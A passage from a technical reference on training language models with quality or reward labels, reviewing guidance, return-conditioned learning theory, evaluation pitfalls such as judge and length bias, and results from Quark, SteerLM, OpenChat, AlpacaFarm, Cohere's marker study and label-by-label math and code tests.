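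In practice, guidance only approximates these figures because it works on one token at a time. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), a paper on image generation, notes that guidance does not in general sample from the simple reweighted distribution. Suppose that half of all answers start with opening A and half with opening B. Half of the A answers always get the top label and the other half never do, while every B answer has an even chance of getting it. Weighting each whole answer by the square of its chance of getting the top label would give A two thirds of the probability. But when the model picks the opening, both openings lead to the top label half the time, so guidance leaves them equally likely.

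*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested guidance towards a label for better-than-average actions in simulated control tasks. The researchers trained once, dropping the label from 10% of examples, and then varied the guidance strength. Performance improved as strength increased, up to a point, and then deteriorated. *MIRO* (2025) describes an image generator that uses guidance between high-reward and low-reward labels, which is the closest match to the formula above.

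For language models, the useful range of strengths seems narrow. When Sanchez and colleagues applied guidance to a 2-billion-parameter programming model, the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first try rose from 19.5% to 20.9% at a strength of 1.5, a gain of about two problems out of 164, then fell to 16.5% at a strength of 2. Guidance did more for style. They contrasted a chatbot's default system message with an edited one that requested, for example, a sad response. At a strength of 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the edited message better in 75% of comparisons. Its relevance to the user's question did not suffer at that strength, but declined from a strength of 4. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that guidance is still not widely used when running language models.

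### Asking for more than the data contain

A user can also ask for a score that no training example reached, such as "very high" when the top label was "high". The model then has to extrapolate. Li and colleagues found small gains when the requested score was just above the training range and worse results when it was further above.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a program that asks for a total reward will get it. They consider runs of $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and make three assumptions:

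- From every starting point, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded runs achieved exactly the requested total.
- An action has its usual result except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The program subtracts each reward from the request as it arrives.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the average reward then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

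Two of these assumptions are easy to satisfy when a model writes a single response. The prompt is the starting point and each token is an action. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so $\epsilon$ is zero if the scorer always gives the same response the same score. The whole reward comes at the end, so the label stays correct throughout the response. The bound is then zero, and a perfect model would always produce a response in the requested tier.

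The assumption about coverage is the weak one because it has to hold for every prompt. If each prompt has one response and a fifth of the responses are in the top tier, four fifths of the prompts have no top-tier response. For those prompts, the model has to infer from other prompts what a top-tier response would look like.

A second theorem covers imperfect training. If we treat the whole response as one action, it limits the loss in average reward to

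$$\frac{\sqrt{2L}}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the correct ones across all labels. Suppose $L$ is 0.0002. If 20% of the responses to each prompt are in the top tier, the loss is at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only 3.5% are, it could be as high as 0.57. This is a worst case, but it shows why a rare label is risky even when the average training loss is low: most of that average comes from the other labels.

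Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated point moving in a plane. The point earned a reward in a central goal region and a penalty in a ring around it. The training runs were random walks, and most walks that reached the goal spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any had a positive total reward. Models trained on these runs never learned to get a positive total, whatever total was requested. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the centre, the same methods did well. Their theory also shows that this kind of training cannot in general combine the good parts of different runs, because each run has only one total. Similarly, a response with a good opening and a wrong conclusion has one label for all its tokens.

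Combining labels makes coverage worse. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, trained a language model to write chemical formulas from lists of desired properties and tested it on 24 goals. On average, asking for the ideal properties worked best. It did worse than guidance or reinforcement learning on four goals, which called for one property to be high and another low, although the two usually rise together. A developer who labels both quality and length could have the same problem when asking for very short top-tier answers, because scores tend to rise with length.

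For such cases, Peysakhovich and Berman predict the next token under each of a set of property lists. They give each prediction a positive or negative weight according to how far its reward is above or below the set's average. With eight lists, this takes nine forward passes per token, one for each list and one without any properties.

### Mistaking luck for skill

A high score in the data doesn't prove that the action behind it was good. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a game that has three options. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, and the third is also a gamble. The recorded players chose each option equally often. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe option and one third took the losing gamble and got lucky. A model trained on the recorded runs and given a target reward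 of 1 chooses these two options in the same proportions, and earns −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the lucky runs still make up a third of those that earned 1.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a goal only if the goal carries no information about the environment's random events. They therefore group runs by behaviour and label each run with its group's average reward. This raised the average result on the board game Connect Four, against an opponent who played partly at random, from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1, and the result on the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81.

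A fact that the model doesn't know has the same effect as a dice roll, even though the model writes every token of the response. Suppose that half of the training responses to obscure questions are guesses, 30% of them right, and the other half are admissions of not knowing. A scorer that checks facts puts right guesses in the top tier, admissions in the middle and wrong guesses at the bottom. Every top-tier response is then a guess, so a model set to the top tier always guesses. On new questions of the same difficulty, about 70% of its answers would belong in the bottom tier. The equivalent of Paster and colleagues' remedy would be to label each guess with the average score of guesses on similar questions.

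Random scoring errors also favour erratic answers over careful ones. If careful answers score 1.0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and erratic ones average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2, then 23% of the erratic answers score above a cut point of 2.0, compared with 2% of the careful ones. In conversations with several turns, the user's replies add real randomness, because a helpful clarification can lift the whole conversation into the top tier.

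### The comparisons a fair test needs

A fair test of the label needs several comparison arms, all starting from the same base model, and one of them should be ordinary training on the same data. Suppose a labelled model scores 60 on some test with the top label and 55 without a label. If ordinary training also gives 60, the label has only recovered the 5 points that labelled training lost.

| Comparison arm | Explanation it rules out if the top label does better |
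|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the same examples, without labels | The examples alone produced the result |
| Labelled training, with no label set | Training with labels improved the model in general, and setting the tier adds nothing |
| Labelled training, with each lower tier set in turn | Any label works as well as the top one |
| Training with shuffled labels, with the top label set | The extra words help even when they carry no information about quality |
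| Ordinary training, with the top label's words in the prompt | The words work as a plain instruction |
| Training on the top tier alone | Discarding the lower tiers would do as well |

Setting the lower tiers at inference also shows whether quality rises steadily from one tier to the next. A large gap between "high" and "low" is weak evidence of a benefit, because a model can easily learn to write worse answers on request. The relevant comparison is between answers generated with the top label and answers from a model trained the ordinary way.

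For the shuffled arm, the developer should shuffle labels within each comparison group. Shuffling across the whole dataset would also remove any difference between tasks, such as mathematics having more top-tier examples than poetry, and the test couldn't separate the effect of information about the task from that of information about the answer.

The plain-instruction arm is easy to overlook because it needs no new training run. An instruction-tuned model may respond to a word like "high" without any training on labels. When Cui and colleagues tested their labels, they also gave them to the ordinary model. A developer who uses new tokens as labels should instead use a sentence such as "Give a high-quality answer" in this arm, since the ordinary model was not trained on the tokens.

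If the top tier is a fifth of the data, one pass through it takes a fifth of the training steps needed for one pass through the full dataset. Five passes match the steps but repeat every example. It is safest to train both models and compare the labelled model with the better one. The analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues gives similar guarantees for labelling and for training on the best runs alone. Labelling uses all the examples, but the model has more to learn because it has to represent every tier.

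Every arm also needs suitable sampling settings. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, changed models' accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. They recommend using the best temperature for each model. This is especially important for guidance, which makes predictions less random and so may partly act like a lower temperature. A guided model should also be compared with an unguided one that has the same compute budget, such as a larger model.

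### Why the scorer can't be the only judge

If the same scorer labels the training data and judges the answers, it gives high scores to mistakes that the model learned from the labels. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in machine translation, where developers use automatic metrics both to select training data and to judge results. They trained the same small model on 80,000 examples chosen either at random or by one of three metrics.

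For translation from English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that same metric. On the metric CometKiwi, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored 73.0, the one trained on the selection of another metric, MetricX, scored 72.1, and the one trained on randomly selected data scored 67.8. On MetricX, the order of the first two was reversed. Selected data beat random data on most metrics, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores don't show which selection was best.

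A different judge doesn't solve the problem if it is closely related to the scorer. In the same experiment, related versions of a metric shared its bias. The distortion was stronger when a metric was used to pick the best of several finished translations. Choosing with Prometheus 2, a language model built to judge text, raised its own rating from 3.54 to 4.06 on a five-point scale, while the rating from COMET, a translation metric, fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Choosing a label for each task by the scorer's ratings is a milder version of this, and if those ratings were also reported as the result, the scorer's errors would affect both the choice of label and the measured effect.

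The main evaluation should use tests with checkable answers, blind human ratings, or a language model from another family with different training data, because the scorer didn't influence any of these. The scorer can still show whether setting the label raises the score, as it was trained to do. If 20% of answers clear the stored cut point for the top tier without the label and 45% do with it, the model has learned the label, but only an independent evaluation can show whether the answers are better.

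### Comparing answers of different lengths

Independent judges can share the scorer's bias towards long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this effect on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares two answers to each of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised this to 64.3%, and asking it for concise answers lowered it to 22.9%. A top label that only makes answers longer could therefore look like a large improvement.

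Their correction fits a formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a + b \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + c\,d_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $a$ is the model's advantage over its opponent. $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The fitted coefficients $b$ and $c$ estimate how much length and difficulty affect the judge's choice. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero and averaging over the instructions estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the two requests gave 51.6% and 41.9%. Across models, the correction also raised the rank correlation between win rates and rankings from human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

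Correcting win rates for length can remove real differences in quality along with the effect of length, as can correcting the scorer's own scores. The correction is also less reliable if nearly all answers under the top label are longer than their opponents, since few pairs of similar length remain to check the estimate. A developer should report win rates with and without the correction. A more direct check is to ask the ordinary model for longer answers until their average length matches that of the top-label answers, and then compare the two sets.

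### Noise, and choosing the best of several labels

Even an unbiased judge leaves sampling error. If the top label wins 55% of comparisons on 500 prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500}} = 0.022$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 percentage points, on either side, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50.6% to 59.4%. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would take about 2,400 prompts. Sampling ten answers to each of the 500 prompts helps less than sampling one answer to each of 5,000 prompts, because the prompts themselves are a sample.

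Small mathematics tests are much noisier. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. When they retested several small reasoning models this way, the reported improvements fell within the base model's variation. Different hardware also moved results by up to 8 points, so all arms of a test should run on the same machines and software. Repeating the test doesn't measure variation between training runs, so each arm also needs more than one training run.

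Picking the label with the highest measured win rate biases the estimate of its effect upwards. Suppose none of the five labels has any effect, and each is tested in 500 comparisons against the ordinary model. Each measured win rate then varies around 50% with a standard error of 2.24 points. The largest of five independent normal errors averages 1.16 standard errors, so the best label appears to gain 2.6 points on average. There is also a 12% chance that at least one label's win rate is significantly above 50% at the usual level. In practice, the errors are usually correlated, because the labels are tested on the same prompts and against the same opposing answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the apparent gain shrinks to 1.8 points.

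Choosing a separate label for each task makes this worse. If the 500 prompts cover ten tasks with 50 prompts each, the standard error within a task is 7.1 points, and the best of five labels with no effect appears to gain 8.2 points. Averaging over the ten tasks doesn't remove this false gain, because choosing the best label inflates every task's result.

The solution is to choose labels on one set of prompts and report results on another. Splitting the 500 prompts in half removes the upward error but widens the interval on the reported win rate to about 6.2 points on either side. Giving the ordinary model the same number of prompts to choose from makes the comparison fairer, but both winning scores are still too high until the developer measures them again on new prompts.

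## What happened when chat models were asked for high-quality answers

Chat models trained with quality labels and then prompted with the top label have usually beaten models trained the ordinary way on the same data. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from setting the label. In the most detailed experiment, researchers changed only the quality labels in one model's prompt, and its win rate differed by about 8 percentage points between the bottom and top settings.

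### Quark: sampling and sorting again and again

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used five tiers to make GPT-2 less toxic. GPT-2 is an early language model that continues text and was never trained to chat. The scorer was Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. The method repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a continuation of each training prompt with the top tier's token in front, and the scorer rates it.
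2. The new texts join a pool of earlier ones, and the software sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into five equal tiers.
3. The model trains on texts from all five tiers, each with its tier's token, under a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2.

As the pool improves, the cut points rise, so a text that started in the top tier can later drop to a lower one. The top label therefore gets stricter during training, which can't happen when a developer labels a fixed dataset once.

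Lu and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 prompts and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic continuation for each prompt. The average was 0.527 for the original GPT-2, 0.218 for reinforcement learning with PPO, and 0.196 for Quark with the top token. However, Perspective supplied both the training and test scores. Human raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, which supports the improvement. They rated Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%, but Quark did better on story prompts from another dataset, at 15% against 8%.

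Lu and colleagues also changed only the token. At every stage of training, toxicity fell steadily from the bottom tier's token to the top tier's, so the model had learned the order of all five labels. They point out that a developer could delete the lower tiers' tokens before releasing the model, so that users could no longer ask for toxic text that way.

Another test came closer to labelling a fixed dataset, because all the new training text came from the original GPT-2 rather than the labelled model. Average worst-case toxicity was 0.291, compared with 0.194 for the full method on the same prompts. If GPT-2's own score on these prompts is about the same as in the main test, labelling the original model's text achieved roughly 70% of the full reduction. The rest came from sampling from the labelled model with the top-tier token and labelling the results.

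The effect of the labels is harder to separate from that of simple selection. A version trained only on the top fifth, without tokens, reached 0.263, which is worse than the full method. A version trained on the same data with the top token always included reached 0.115, although its text became less fluent and much more repetitive. A token that never changes carries no information about quality, so the labels can't explain the gap between these two versions. Something else about the runs must have differed, and it may also account for part of the full method's advantage.

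### SteerLM: a number for each attribute

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied labels to chat models. The scorer was a language model trained on human ratings from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations. It wrote seven numbers from 0 to 9 for each response, rating its quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. A second model, with 43 billion parameters, learned to produce each response from the prompt and these numbers. At inference, the researchers set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0.

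The models answered the 80 prompts in the Vicuna benchmark. GPT-4 scored each answer alongside ChatGPT's from 1 to 10, once in each order to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. The table shows total scores as a percentage of ChatGPT's total, and each row adds one change to the row above it.

| Training | Percentage of ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|
| All Open Assistant conversations, no labels | 79.7 |
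| Human ratings added as labels | 96.2 |
| Further training on the 3,400 best-rated examples | 98.1 |
| Scorer's ratings used as labels instead of human ones | 102.7 |
| Two more datasets, labelled by the scorer | 103.7 |
| Another round on the model's own answers, sampled at top quality and rescored | 104.2 |

Adding the labels had by far the largest effect, 16.5 percentage points. The scorer's ratings also made better labels than the human ratings it was trained on. Dong and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent human annotators, some of whom were stricter than others. They report that the percentages vary by only 0.2 points between evaluations, but that figure comes from grading the same answers again and leaves out the larger uncertainty from having only 80 prompts.

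The first two rows compare a labelled model at its top setting with a model trained in the ordinary way on the same conversations. The data therefore can't explain the difference, but the labelled model might have done just as well without the label in its prompt. Length could also be an explanation, since GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and the final model's averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's.

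To check for this, Dong and colleagues had 12 volunteers rank answers from three models without knowing which model wrote them. From the rankings, they estimated that SteerLM would beat ChatGPT 59% of the time, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the judge. They conclude that GPT-4's bias is slight. But human judges can also prefer longer answers, as *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a comparison of training methods, found with its paid annotators. The uncertainty intervals on the human ratings of SteerLM and ChatGPT also overlap widely.

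Dong and colleagues changed the toxicity and humour labels at inference. They took 100 conversations in which people had tried hard to provoke a model and raised the toxicity label from 0 to 3, 6 and 9. Average toxicity, which Perspective scores from 0 to 1, rose with each increase, from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, but stayed near the bottom of the scale even at the highest setting.

The humour label had more visible effects. When a user asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or below it said it didn't know any. When asked about a good way to spend a day, the model replied at the highest setting, "By spending it with you, of course!" These are single examples, and they concern style. A sweep of the quality label from 0 to 9 would have measured how that label affects the quality of answers.

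*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that a modified version of SteerLM for dialogue drifted far from the instruction-tuned model it started from and reached a very high perplexity, meaning its text had become improbable as ordinary language. This version differed from the original SteerLM in its training data and procedure, so the problem may not be general, but it is a reason to check fluency as well as the requested attribute.

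### OpenChat: labelling by source

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used the source of each conversation as a proxy for quality instead of scoring individual responses. It trained Llama 2 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, roughly 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. Each conversation was labelled with its source, and GPT-4 conversations got ten times as much weight in the loss. At inference, every prompt had the GPT-4 label.

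Wang and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two changes and with neither, so the effect of each change can be seen separately. The table shows the models' average win rates against older OpenAI models on three benchmarks of open-ended questions, with language models as judges.

| | Equal weights | GPT-4 conversations weighted ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 52.7% | 60.5% |
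| Source labels | 74.0% | 77.3% |

Labels raised the win rate by 21.3 percentage points without the weights and by 16.8 with them. The weights raised it by 7.8 points without labels and by 3.3 with them. A model trained on the GPT-4 conversations alone, without labels, reached a win rate of 64.5%. This experiment gives the strongest result for labels of any of the chat experiments, and it compares them with both ordinary training and filtering.

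The label may reflect more than quality, however. People chose which model to ask, so the two groups of conversations may differ in their questions as well as their answers. GPT-4's answers also have a recognizable style, which a GPT-4 judge may favour. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score 128 conversations from each source and found a difference in quality, but the same bias could have affected those scores. A reward model scoring each response would have ranked some GPT-3.5 answers above some GPT-4 ones, so these labels aren't equivalent to reward tiers.

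Wang and colleagues then replaced the GPT-4 label in the prompt with the GPT-3.5 label, without retraining the model. They report a substantial drop in performance, so the model had learned to distinguish the two sources. But every training conversation had one of the two labels, so this model can't be used to compare the top label fairly with no label.

### Two labels that made a model worse

The setup in *AlpacaFarm* was almost ideal for teaching a model a quality label. The researchers started with LLaMA 7B, an open model, and instruction-tuned it on 10,000 examples. The tuned model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and simulated annotators (prompted language models) chose the better one. The researchers then trained the model on both answers, with a token marking each as preferred or not. Every instruction had one preferred answer and one that wasn't, so the model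 couldn't predict the label from the instruction alone.

The labelled model received the token for preferred answers at inference, and its answers to 805 instructions were compared with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. It won 32.4% of comparisons, while the model it started from had won 36.7%. Further training on the preferred answers alone gave a win rate of 36.6%, and PPO gave 46.8%. The labelled model scored 1.8 standard errors below its starting model if the two measurements are independent, so the drop could be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

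The judges were also simulated annotators, which agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. The labelled model had done poorly during development, so the researchers didn't ask people to judge it.

They suggest that a reward model may be important. It learns from all the comparisons at once, so it can smooth out individual mistakes, whereas here each label came directly from one comparison. Some labels were wrong because the simulation deliberately adds random errors to imitate inconsistent people. The two answers in each comparison also came from the same model, so the preferred one may often have been only slightly better, and it could still be poor if the other was worse.

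*AlpacaFarm* also reports a result of 35.6% for a version of Quark. That version trains only on the best tier, so it doesn't test whether labels for different tiers help.

### Treasure Hunt: quality among ninety markers

The experiment closest to the method in this reference comes from D'souza and colleagues at Cohere, whose work on label dropout appeared earlier. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.7 million instruction examples in 23 languages. Their 90 labels, which they call markers, fall into 13 categories, including task, domain, language, format, length and style.

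Two of the categories concern quality. One is an exact score, which came from Cohere's own reward model for a subset of the data. The other is a bucket from 1 to 4, with 1 the highest. The buckets are quartiles of the scores within each language, so a language with inflated scores can't fill the top bucket. They don't correct for differences in scores between tasks, though the task and domain markers may help the model account for these.

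Because of label dropout, each marker appeared in only about a quarter of the training prompts it applied to, but every response began with its full set of markers. The trained model can therefore generate its own markers before it answers, and users can override its predictions by adding markers to the prompt.

#### Changing only the quality markers

D’souza and colleagues ran the quality test on m-ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions translated into the model's 23 languages. They put only quality markers in the prompt and tried each of the four buckets in turn. The reward model that had scored the training data then judged the answers against those from a model trained on the same examples without markers.

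The win rate rose from 48.2% with the lowest bucket to 56.5% with the highest. The same model wrote all the answers, so the quality markers must have caused the 8.3-point difference. This is direct evidence that a chat model can learn reward tiers across many tasks and languages and that a user can then choose the tier.

The test changed two markers at once, the bucket and an exact score, so it can't separate their effects. D'souza and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of the bucket's training scores in the language of the question. Because each bucket covers a quarter of the data, the score was near the 99th percentile of all scored answers in that language for bucket 1 and near the 24th for bucket 4. The bottom setting was therefore a request for answers near the top of the lowest quarter, which probably made the gap smaller than a request for the worst answers would have.

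A gap of 8.3 points is small compared with what ideal labels could achieve. If the quartiles had been cut among answers to the same question and the model had learned them perfectly, answers from the top quarter would beat a randomly chosen answer 87.5% of the time and answers from the bottom quarter 12.5% of the time, a gap of 75 points. Quartiles cut within a language can't come close to this, because much of the variation in scores comes from the question, which the model can't change. The model may also be unable to write answers as good as the best in its training data, some of which may have come from people or stronger models.

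The reward model used to label the training data also graded the answers, so the result shows only that the markers control whatever that model measures. D’souza and colleagues accurately describe this as control over quality "as annotated in the training data".

#### The headline gain of 5.7 points

The paper's best-known figure comes from a different test, in which the prompts had no markers and so didn't ask the model for high quality. The test used the English version of the same benchmark, Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o judged the model's answers against those of Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google. The win rate was 32.1% with ordinary training and 37.8% with marker training.

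GPT-4o had no part in scoring the training data, which makes this better evidence of improved answers than the bucket test. But the model was trained with all the markers together, and the experiment included no version without the quality markers. The pattern across subjects suggests that the gain came from the other markers. It was 9.1 points in domains that each made up less than 5% of the training data, such as law, medicine and finance. A domain marker could plausibly help there by linking a legal question to the few legal examples in the data, but there is no obvious reason for a quality marker to help more in law than in programming.

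The markers may also help by acting as a short plan, since the model writes down the task, domain, format and expected length before it answers. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit without choosing a quality tier.

#### Length is easier to control

D'souza and colleagues also tested length markers on prompts with instructions such as "using 199 words or less". The ordinary model broke the limit in 36.6% of cases, compared with 24.7% for the model trained with markers when it had to infer the length marker from the instruction. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a length marker giving the number, violations fell to 1.3%. They fell to 0.75% when another language model read the original prompt and added suitable markers.

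Part of the last improvement may come from a difference in units. The instruction sets a limit in words, but the marker gives the length in tokens, and the software that counted them treats punctuation marks as separate tokens. A response of 199 tokens normally has fewer than 199 words, so the model could slightly exceed its target and still stay within the word limit.

Even so, this is strong evidence that a model can follow a numerical label. Quality labels may not work as well, because length is much easier to learn. Software can measure a training response's length almost without error, and the model can give both short and long answers to nearly any question. But a quality score is another model's estimate, and a better answer may require knowledge that the model being trained lacks.

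In the length test, adding a marker for the question's subject to the length marker raised the win rate against reference answers from 21.2% to 24.7%, with GPT-4o as judge, while violations rose only from 1.3% to 1.9%. The answers improved even though the added marker specified a subject rather than a level of quality.

### A test from 2026

Li and colleagues ran a more recent test on an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Most of their evidence concerns code and recommendations, but one task is open-ended text. It uses the same collection of provocative prompts as Quark, and a label can specify, for example, a non-toxicity score above 0.85 for the response.

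As reported earlier, ordinary tier labels reduced toxicity only slightly more than filtering did, and labels that set a minimum reduced it further. Filtering is a more demanding baseline than an untrained model. But toxicity is only one part of quality, and a non-toxic reply can still be dull or irrelevant. The task was also to continue provocative text, so it can't show whether the top label would make a chat model's explanations clearer or its advice more useful.

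### The top label against the bottom one, and against none

The most direct way to test whether users should set the top quality label would be to give the same model the same questions with and without it, and have one independent judge compare the answers. D'souza and colleagues made this kind of comparison for length, but in their quality test they compared each bucket with a separately trained model, so the effect of the top quality label has to be estimated indirectly.

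One estimate of the top label's effect assumes that the model without a label falls halfway between the lowest and highest buckets. Its win rate against the ordinary model would then be 52.4%, and the top label would add 4.1 points. The theory predicts this midpoint when the model's answers without a label are an even mixture of the four tiers and the tiers are evenly spaced.

The other estimate uses the headline result. Against Gemma2-9B, ordinary training won 32.1% of comparisons, which is odds of 0.473, and training with markers won 37.8%, which is odds of 0.608. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, dividing the second by the first gives the odds of the marked model beating the ordinary one directly:

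$$\frac{0.608}{0.473} = 1.285, \qquad \frac{1.285}{1 + 1.285} = 56.2\%$$

This is close to the 56.5% for the top bucket, so the top label would add only 0.3 points to the gain from training with markers. The calculation is rough, because the two tests used different judges and one was only in English. Together, the estimates suggest that setting the label to the top bucket gained somewhere between 0 and 4 points, well below the 8.3-point gap between the top and bottom buckets.

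The two gaps can differ even more. In the mathematics experiment by Luo and colleagues, a negative review in the prompt lowered accuracy far more than a positive one raised it. Quark's toxicity fell steadily from tier to tier, and OpenChat did worse with the GPT-3.5 label, which shows that those models had learned their labels. These results are therefore only weak evidence that the top label gives better answers than no label.

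The gains over ordinary training are larger, at 16.5 points in SteerLM and 21.3 in OpenChat. The Bayes formula helps explain why they vary with the data, since a rarer label can raise an answer's probability more. GPT-4 conversations were only about 9% of OpenChat's data, so if that share was similar across questions, the top label could make some answers nearly 12 times as likely. Ordinary training on the same data mostly teaches the model to imitate GPT-3.5. In *AlpacaFarm*, half of the answers had the top label, so the label could at most double an answer's probability, and both halves came from the same model. Labels help most when good answers are a small and clearly different part of the data, and when the developer would otherwise train on all the data in the same way.

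## Why the highest label is not always the best: results on mathematics and code

Software can check the answers to mathematics and programming problems, so tests in these subjects don't depend on a judge's taste. Cui and colleagues ran such tests with each of their five labels. In mathematics, the upper labels worked about equally well. In programming, the top label was hardly better than ordinary training, while some lower labels were much better.

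The study offers only indirect evidence about reward-model tiers in instruction tuning. Its scorer is a language model with a rubric, and its results for individual labels come from continued pretraining, in which a partly trained model learns from more text before any instruction tuning. For the instruction-tuned models, Cui and colleagues report one set of scores per labelled model and don't compare labels.

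### Small gains in instruction tuning

Cui and colleagues instruction-tuned a model with 7.5 billion parameters on three datasets, with and without labels, and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks. With labels, the average rose from 36.5 to 37.7 on a general-purpose dataset, from 49.2 to 50.0 on OpenThinker, a collection of worked solutions to mathematics, programming and science questions, and from 43.7 to 45.4 on a set of long examples. On the long examples, the average reached 46.1 when the tiers came from pairwise comparisons instead of rubric marks.

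On each dataset, a single benchmark accounts for between a third and a half of the gain from the rubric labels. For the general dataset, it is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The IFEval score rose from 47.5 to 52.7. For OpenThinker, it is the small AIME 2024 test.

The labels in the instruction data may not have caused these gains, because the two models had already gone through continued pretraining, one with labels and one without. Before instruction tuning, the labelled model was 6.3 points ahead on a different set of benchmarks, so its lead of one or two points afterwards could be what remained of that advantage.

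Cui and colleagues suggest that labels help less at this stage because instruction data are already heavily curated, which leaves less difference in quality to learn from. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes the making of the OpenThinker data, offers some independent support. It tested several ways of discarding weak answers, and none beat keeping them all. For mathematics, models trained on answers that GPT had verified averaged 40.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 41.6 for models trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers. If removing the answers that look worst doesn't improve training, labelling them is unlikely to help much.

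In those experiments, choosing better questions improved results by 4% for mathematics and 6% for code compared with choosing at random. But labels, unlike filters, gain little from differences between questions.

Pairwise comparisons did better on the long examples, which suggests that curation isn't the whole explanation. The rubric had probably missed some real differences.

### The score under each label

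For the label-by-label tests, Cui and colleagues started with a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on 95 billion tokens of unlabelled text. They trained it further on one of two collections, Crane Math or Swallow Code, with a label at the start of each document. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues made Swallow Code by having a language model rewrite public Python programs in a uniform style (*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, 2025). The developers of the open model Olmo 3 created Crane Math for it by having another model rewrite mathematical web pages as clear, step-by-step explanations (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

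The table shows the percentage of problems solved. MATH contains competition problems, and MBPP contains short Python tasks. The ordinary model's row gives the best of its results when prompted with each of the five labels and with no label.

| Training and label | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |
| Labelled training, no label set | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
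| "low" | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| "medium-low" | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| "medium" | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| "medium-high" | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| "high" | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |

The top label does not score best in any column, but it comes close in mathematics. On GSM8K, "medium" leads by 2.7 points, though some of that lead is probably chance, because the labels on either side of it score about the same as "high". On MATH, the top two labels score almost the same. A developer who always set "high" for mathematics would lose little accuracy.

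On GSM8K, setting the label to "low" lowered the score by 19.5 points compared with no label, while "high" raised it by only 1.2. As in the chat experiments, the gap between the top and bottom labels greatly overstates what the top label adds. On MATH, "high" raised the score by 13.3 points over no label, but 3.7 of those points only made up for a loss, because the model trained with labels did worse than the ordinary model when given no label. Label dropout might have prevented that loss.

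In programming, "medium-low" was best on both tests, and "high" beat ordinary training by only 0.4 and 0.7 points. HumanEval is so small that differences of two or three points between the middle labels could easily be due to chance. The gap between "medium-low" and "high" on that test is 8.8 points, or about 14 problems, which is less likely to be due to chance.

Cui and colleagues report the MBPP score without a label as 40.1 in their main results but 47.8 in their error analysis, so the gain from "high" over no label could be 10.2 or 2.5 points.

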